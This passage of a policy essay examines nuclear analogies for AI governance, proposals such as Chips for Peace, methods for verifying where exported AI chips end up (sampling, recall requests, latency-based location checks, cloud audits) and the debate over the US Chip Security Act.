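For her review of nuclear comparisons in AI research, Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and followed up the reference lists of those she selected. A work had to engage in some depth with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. Hatz excluded proposals to extend existing treaties to particular military uses of AI. The 43 works that remained deal with four subjects:

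- the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it
- strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and limits on supply
- international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA
- domestic safety rules, including liability and the reporting of accidents

Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers have applied nuclear concepts to AI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, a country may hold back from seeking dominance if its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

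Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project despite tight security, which led the philosopher Toby Ord to doubt that a leading AI developer could keep its methods secret long enough to do safety work at the last moment. Nuclear history also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because in 1946 the United States formally proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, though the Soviet Union rejected it.

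Hatz is right that a policy's failure can be instructive, but that is true of almost any historical comparison. It doesn't show that nuclear history is more instructive than, say, the failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption software. The selection of works can't settle this either, because a researcher who thought the comparison useless probably wouldn't write a paper that met the criteria.

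### The case against the analogy

The critics whose objections Hatz summarises think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for nuclear institutions to serve as a model. AI has uses throughout the economy, so a country that cannot buy AI chips may fall behind in medicine, banking and research, whereas one that cannot buy highly enriched uranium loses little.

Private companies also lead AI development. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and owned the factories, so they could negotiate limits on their own programmes. An agreement on AI would have to bind companies that know more about the technology than the officials regulating them.

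Governments also disagree about the danger. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, and nuclear inspectors have an official figure for how much plutonium could make one, 8 kg. No one can say how many H100s, running for how long, would produce something comparably dangerous. This disagreement makes the other two problems worse, because governments are unlikely to accept large economic costs, or impose them on their most valuable companies, to prevent a harm they don't agree exists. The technology may also have changed by the time they agree. The IAEA took about 13 years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

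Supporters of hardware controls mostly reply by proposing narrower controls. Belfield would regulate only the largest training runs, which perhaps five to ten companies can afford, and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. Private ownership then matters less, because a government can supervise ten large companies much as it supervises banks. Baker thinks governments could make the problems of verifying AI agreements manageable with enough preparation. To deal with the disagreement about risk, Baker suggests starting with a limited inspection system that governments can extend when support grows. The IAEA's inspections developed this way, with a major extension after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

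The reply about private companies is fairly convincing, at least while so few of them can train the largest models. Narrowing the target is a weaker answer to the first objection, because it assumes that dangerous abilities will keep requiring enormous training runs. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a lot or distributed training became practical. DeepSeek's V3, for example, stayed well below the EU's threshold. A limited inspection system also needs some initial agreement on its purpose.

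### Who agreed to the rules

Even a control that worked perfectly would need other countries' consent, or enough pressure to work without their consent. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, but it offered the others peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, in return for restraint. Nearly every country accepted this unequal bargain. By Baker's count in 2023, only ten states had not made a binding promise to forgo nuclear weapons.

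The chip controls are largely one country's policy against a rival. Some allies cooperate, particularly on chipmaking equipment, but no treaty sets out what other countries must do or what they get in return. A government that joins a treaty promises to act against violations on its territory. Singapore had no such obligation over chips, and could prosecute alleged smugglers only for fraud.

American policy researchers have proposed incentives, but these depend on what each country can offer the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended ranking countries in tiers and using chips as leverage over "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) advised the US government to tighten controls and help other countries use AI applications, partly so that they would want less frontier compute of their own. Both are sensible ways to pursue American interests. They give a country like Malaysia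 a reason to make a deal with Washington, but not to see the controls as a shared rule.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a bargain closer to the nuclear one. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Member states would make three commitments:

- They would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, to common safety standards.
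- They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer countries.
- They would stop non-members from undermining the agreement, partly through export controls on chips and limits on cloud computing.

The commitments are meant to support one another. Shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and export controls would keep non-members from using laxer rules to attract developers. International experts and other members would check each country's compliance, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join.

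Belfield's plan for a Secure Chips Agreement works similarly. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant, and a country that failed could qualify later. Under the present American rules, even a country with exemplary AI safety laws cannot qualify this way. The conditions for selling H200s to China, for example, partly serve to protect American customers.

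A common objection is that either arrangement would lock in existing inequality between countries. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centres offering AI chips. In another data set that Gomes uses, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. Countries with almost no capacity would be agreeing to limits on acquiring what the leading countries already have. Belfield concedes that critics could call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the nuclear treaty. Gomes also argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored services.

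O'Keefe proposes making the benefits generous and letting the recipients help design them. They could include cheap access to advanced models, help adapting those models to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. But O'Keefe warns against sharing chips or model weights in a form that a country could keep after leaving the agreement. This protects the agreement, but it keeps poorer members dependent on services that richer ones can withdraw, whereas a country that bought a reactor under the nuclear bargain owned it.

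O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member of the agreement, but expects that excluding it would seriously weaken the agreement if China built an independent chip industry. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two superpowers supported the later Non-Proliferation Treaty once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Chinese government has little reason to accept limits on chips while it sees those limits mainly as a way to hold China back.

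## Checks that could close the gaps

The US government doesn't need a treaty with China to check on chips that American companies sell abroad. It could require inspections, make owners send in particular chips on request, or verify chips' approximate locations over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald compare ten such methods and think all of them could be in use within about a year. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out most of them.

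### Ten methods and their ratings

The last column gives a known case, or a type of case, that each method might have caught.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Direct sales without a licence, such as those by Applied Materials |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | The replica servers, if inspectors switch machines on |
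| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive | Machines leaving a data centre |
| Live video tours | Medium | Relatively invasive | Sites too small for the chips ordered |
| Requests to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Chips that Megaspeed could not show to Nvidia |
| Timing a chip's reply | High | Not invasive | Chips running in the wrong country |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Megaspeed's unclear ownership |
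| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Nvidia's approval of Megaspeed |
| Comparing use with line of business | Low | Not invasive | Janford Realtor, the Florida front company |
| Audits of cloud providers | Medium | Relatively invasive | Large rentals by undeclared customers |

Avellar and Grunewald rated each method's effectiveness against three kinds of opponent: state-linked organisations with ample resources, companies that buy through shells, and brokers set up to resell chips. A method rates "high" if all of them would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could get round it, and "low" if one with moderate resources could do so alone. Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

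The high rating for inspections applies to a stricter kind than those in the Super Micro case, where the alleged conspirators got replicas past both the company's auditors and a government inspection. In the inspections Avellar and Grunewald have in mind, inspectors would get the names and credentials of the site's staff in advance, examine labels for tampering and make sure that the machines worked.

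The low rating for comparing a customer's purchases with its line of business assumes that a smuggler is careful and would choose a front company that could plausibly need chips. Some real smugglers were less careful. This check could have exposed Janford Realtor, nominally a property company, at almost no cost.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip at a site. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips on record and 500 are missing. By the formula that nuclear inspectors use, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap requires a random sample of

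10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/500)) ≈ 60 chips.

| Missing from 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 500 | 60 |
| 5,000 | 6 |

The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing. A sample of 60 would also be enough at a site with 100,000 chips and 5,000 missing. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale smuggling with few checks, but it is poor at finding somebody selling a few chips on the side.

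The calculation holds only if the record is true and complete. If a company received 2,000 chips that were never recorded, inspectors could find every chip in their sample and learn nothing about those 2,000. Inspectors must also choose the sample themselves, at random, and the company must not have time to bring in chips from another site. Finally, inspectors must be able to recognise a genuine chip. If nine in ten of the servers in the Super Micro audit were dummies, switching on just two at random would have given the auditors a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy.

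An out-of-date record causes false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year. If nobody had updated the record for a year, a sample of 60 would include at least one of the discarded chips about 24 per cent of the time. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the chip had failed or gone to China.

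### Who inspects

BIS has too few officers to visit many sites, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists for chip exports yet. The main risk is that auditors will want to please whoever hires them, like the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are hired affects what they report. In a field experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a new way of auditing factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.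 BIS could copy all three changes, although a chip auditor in Johor might face more determined deception than a pollution auditor in Gujarat.

Video is cheaper than a visit. An auditor can watch fixed cameras, or direct an employee who carries a camera through the data centre and opens particular racks. The company could use AI to fake the video, so the auditor should make unexpected requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code. Even genuine video shows little about whether a machine works, which is one reason to save visits for sites that look suspicious.

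### Calling chips back

BIS could also choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine the chips and send them back. Failure to deliver them would lead to an investigation.

This might have worked well with Megaspeed, where Nvidia could not account for about 37 per cent of the processors. If those really were missing, seven requests would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether or not Megaspeed was willing to open its boxes.

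The deadline has to be shorter than the time needed to fetch a chip from wherever it went, so this method is weaker where the restricted country is close. The embassy also needs secure storage and people who can tell a genuine chip from a relabelled one. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few risky places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the work of replacing faulty chips, but that is true only of very large owners. At the rate in the study, a company with 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year, so one round of 60 requests would add 13 per cent. A company with 10,000 chips replaces only about 45, so the same round would more than double the work. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacement chips from a reserve.

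### Timing a reply

The cheapest way to check chips continuously may be to measure how quickly they answer a message. The check works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. And since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so

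maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. Signals travel about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so the limit would be 1,500 km if part of the route might be a radio link.

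How useful the limit is depends on where the landmark is. A reply through fibre from Hong Kong to a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out Hong Kong or Guangzhou, because both are within 1,000 km. Showing that a chip near Hanoi was outside China would require a reply in little more than a millisecond.

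A slow reply is inconclusive because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A quick reply shows only that the chip's key is nearby, so the check fails if someone extracts the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting this key as the main security problem. Timing also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in an approved location may be serving a customer in Shanghai.

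The published tests are still limited. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype that worked on H100s. They also describe how interfering with the network or the landmarks could distort the measurements, and suggest countering this with a register of each chip's approved location and more landmarks near risky borders.

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, studied how reply times vary even without tampering. The operator of the check has to accept slow honest replies or it will keep accusing innocent owners, but every extra millisecond it allows adds about 100 km to the distance a cheater can conceal. In simulations of ordinary 5G mobile networks, honest replies took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds, which makes the check nearly useless for telling neighbouring countries apart.

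Their solution is to build a radio into the chip's package and install a private 5G station at each data centre. In the simulation, this reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply that had travelled an extra 300 km. With ordinary 5G, the system rejected every reply only when the extra distance reached 2,000 km. These results are good, but they come from simulating a single device on an otherwise idle network. The design also needs new hardware, and the chip stops computing if it fails to confirm its location.

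The basic version is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) at under $1 million, and the cost of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about a tenth of what BIS's enforcement unit received for fiscal 2026, and chipmakers could pay it.

A timing check would have been a serious obstacle to the alleged Super Micro scheme, because replicas can't sign a message and genuine chips running in China could not have responded quickly enough to a landmark in Southeast Asia. But a chip still in its box can't respond either, and Company-1's supposed servers were in a warehouse. The rule would therefore need a deadline for a chip's first response, and inspectors would have to visit owners whose chips did not respond.

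### Registers and ownership checks

Sampling and return requests both need a list of chips and their owners. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central register of chip serial numbers that also covers chips that change owners abroad. Chip owners would have to report each transfer, as owners of large radioactive sources in the United States do, but many would be foreign resellers with little reason to cooperate.

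A register could still expose some cheating by itself. BIS could look for a serial number listed at two sites, or a company that had bought more chips than its building could power. Rival companies and foreign spies would want to know how many chips each owner has, so the register would need good security.

Under stricter customer checks, an exporter would have to establish who ultimately owned a risky customer, who ran it and where the chips would go before making a sale. The exporter would then search sanctions lists and company records for links to restricted buyers. Commercial software can do much of this search, but the results depend on the quality of its data. Even C4ADS, which traced Megaspeed's ownership, did not establish whether the owners had ties to China.

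Auditors could then check that exporters had done this work. An exporter might avoid an audit by not reporting that a customer had passed the size threshold, so BIS would compare the exporter's reports with shipping records. Neither measure would have stopped Hao Global, the Texas company with the empty office, unless the duty also covered sales inside the United States.

### Auditing cloud providers

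When a customer rents chips, an auditor can estimate how much computing it received:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips.

Take 760 H100s, about the number at which the remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to apply. If they run for 30 days at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the customer gets

(990 × 10^12) × 0.35 × 2,592,000 × 760 ≈ 6.8 × 10^23 operations,

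about a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills. If it doesn't measure the share of peak achieved, it has to assume one, and the estimate will be wrong by the same proportion as that assumption.

According to Ansari, cloud companies already collect most of the records this requires. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Detecting training also would not show whether a customer qualified for the exception for recommender systems, because companies train those too.

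Chips that counted their own operations would make auditors less dependent on the provider's figures. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

### The Chip Security Act

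Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips (AGORA, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a further version as an addition to the annual defence bill. The text, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives Commerce more time and more choice:

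- Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days on the methods it plans to use, and has a year to require a method that shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination.
- It may choose regular audits, confirmation by a trustworthy American operator, timed replies or other methods, and may vary them by country and company.
- It may keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information, but doesn't have to.
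- It may waive the rules if they place an undue burden on American companies competing with foreign chipmakers.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely), a mechanism that stops the chip from working outside an approved area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The 5G design would need both a hardware change and the ability to stop the chip from working, so it goes well beyond what the amendment calls for.

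The blogger Laiba Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version mentions only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. Commerce could fix this by requiring random visits in its own rules. Rehman also thinks the register should be compulsory, and points out that stronger methods might not become mandatory until about four years after the law passed.

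On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Techkoll reports in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) that the Chip Security Act is one of three export measures in the text, and that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The tracking rules may differ from the June version, since negotiators softened at least one of the other measures.

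The bill was not yet law on 9 December, but its prospects are good. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A former official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld says the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access.

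### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, opposes the Act. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the SIA's president rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The SIA also says rushed security features would be costly and could reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips.

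Nvidia's own work is strong evidence that location checks are feasible. The company has developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and plans to offer it first on Blackwell chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who supports the Act, says Nvidia privately told him that the Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. This account comes from Newsroom America's November 2026 summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

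Foster's account concerns a private conversation, but it is consistent with Nvidia's software. Neither shows that tracking works against an owner who wants to defeat it. The software is optional and runs under the data-centre operator's control, so the operator can remove it, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. It helps a company keep track of its own machines but is much less useful for catching smugglers.

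"Untested" is therefore a fairer objection than "infeasible". The SIA issued its statement on 3 March, before the committee approved the revised bill. The revised bill lets Commerce choose audits, so the SIA's complaint about on-chip mechanisms applies less to it. The industry is also divided. NBC News reported in June that several companies had signed a letter supporting the Act, including GeoComply, which sells location-checking software and would presumably gain from the law.

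Security specialists worry that any new way of communicating with a chip gives attackers another way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government could obtain the device's keys to listen to calls, but only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a location check reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but not the owner's data. Still, a badly written update could introduce a flaw into many chips at once.

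China's government has taken advantage of such fears. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip, hidden functions that would let an outsider track or disable it, and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet by the Act's supporters, says that they don't want these things either and quotes the bill's clause on kill switches.

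That clause limits what Congress is asking for, but it doesn't let a foreign buyer check what is inside a chip. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a harmless requirement would give the impression of growing US government control over American AI technology. Chipmakers could let outside experts examine the code, which would reassure some customers. The Chinese government would probably object anyway, since it has its own reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its criticism of the three export measures in July. An audit avoids the worry about hidden functions altogether, but it requires letting inspectors into the building.

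### Chips already sold

No new rule can make a smuggled chip report its location. Its holder won't install the update needed for that, and inspectors can't enter a data centre in China without permission. These proposals therefore won't work on the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China before 2026.

Chips that foreign companies hold legally are easier to deal with. Many can already sign messages, so a firmware update might be enough if the owner agreed to install it. The June text would apply to a chip when it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An older chip would come under the rules if its owner resold it, but not if it stayed where it was. Chips inside the United States would be exempt, so a front company could still buy them there and send them abroad without reporting anything.

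BIS could reach more of the older chips by requiring a data centre that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips to show first that it still has its chips from the last generation. This would work on growing companies, much like the threat of future export restrictions in the remote-access rule, but not on a smuggler who had closed the business. If Congress passes the Act this month, Commerce takes the full year, and sales keep growing at the recent rate, chips sold before the requirement begins will supply about 16 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2029.
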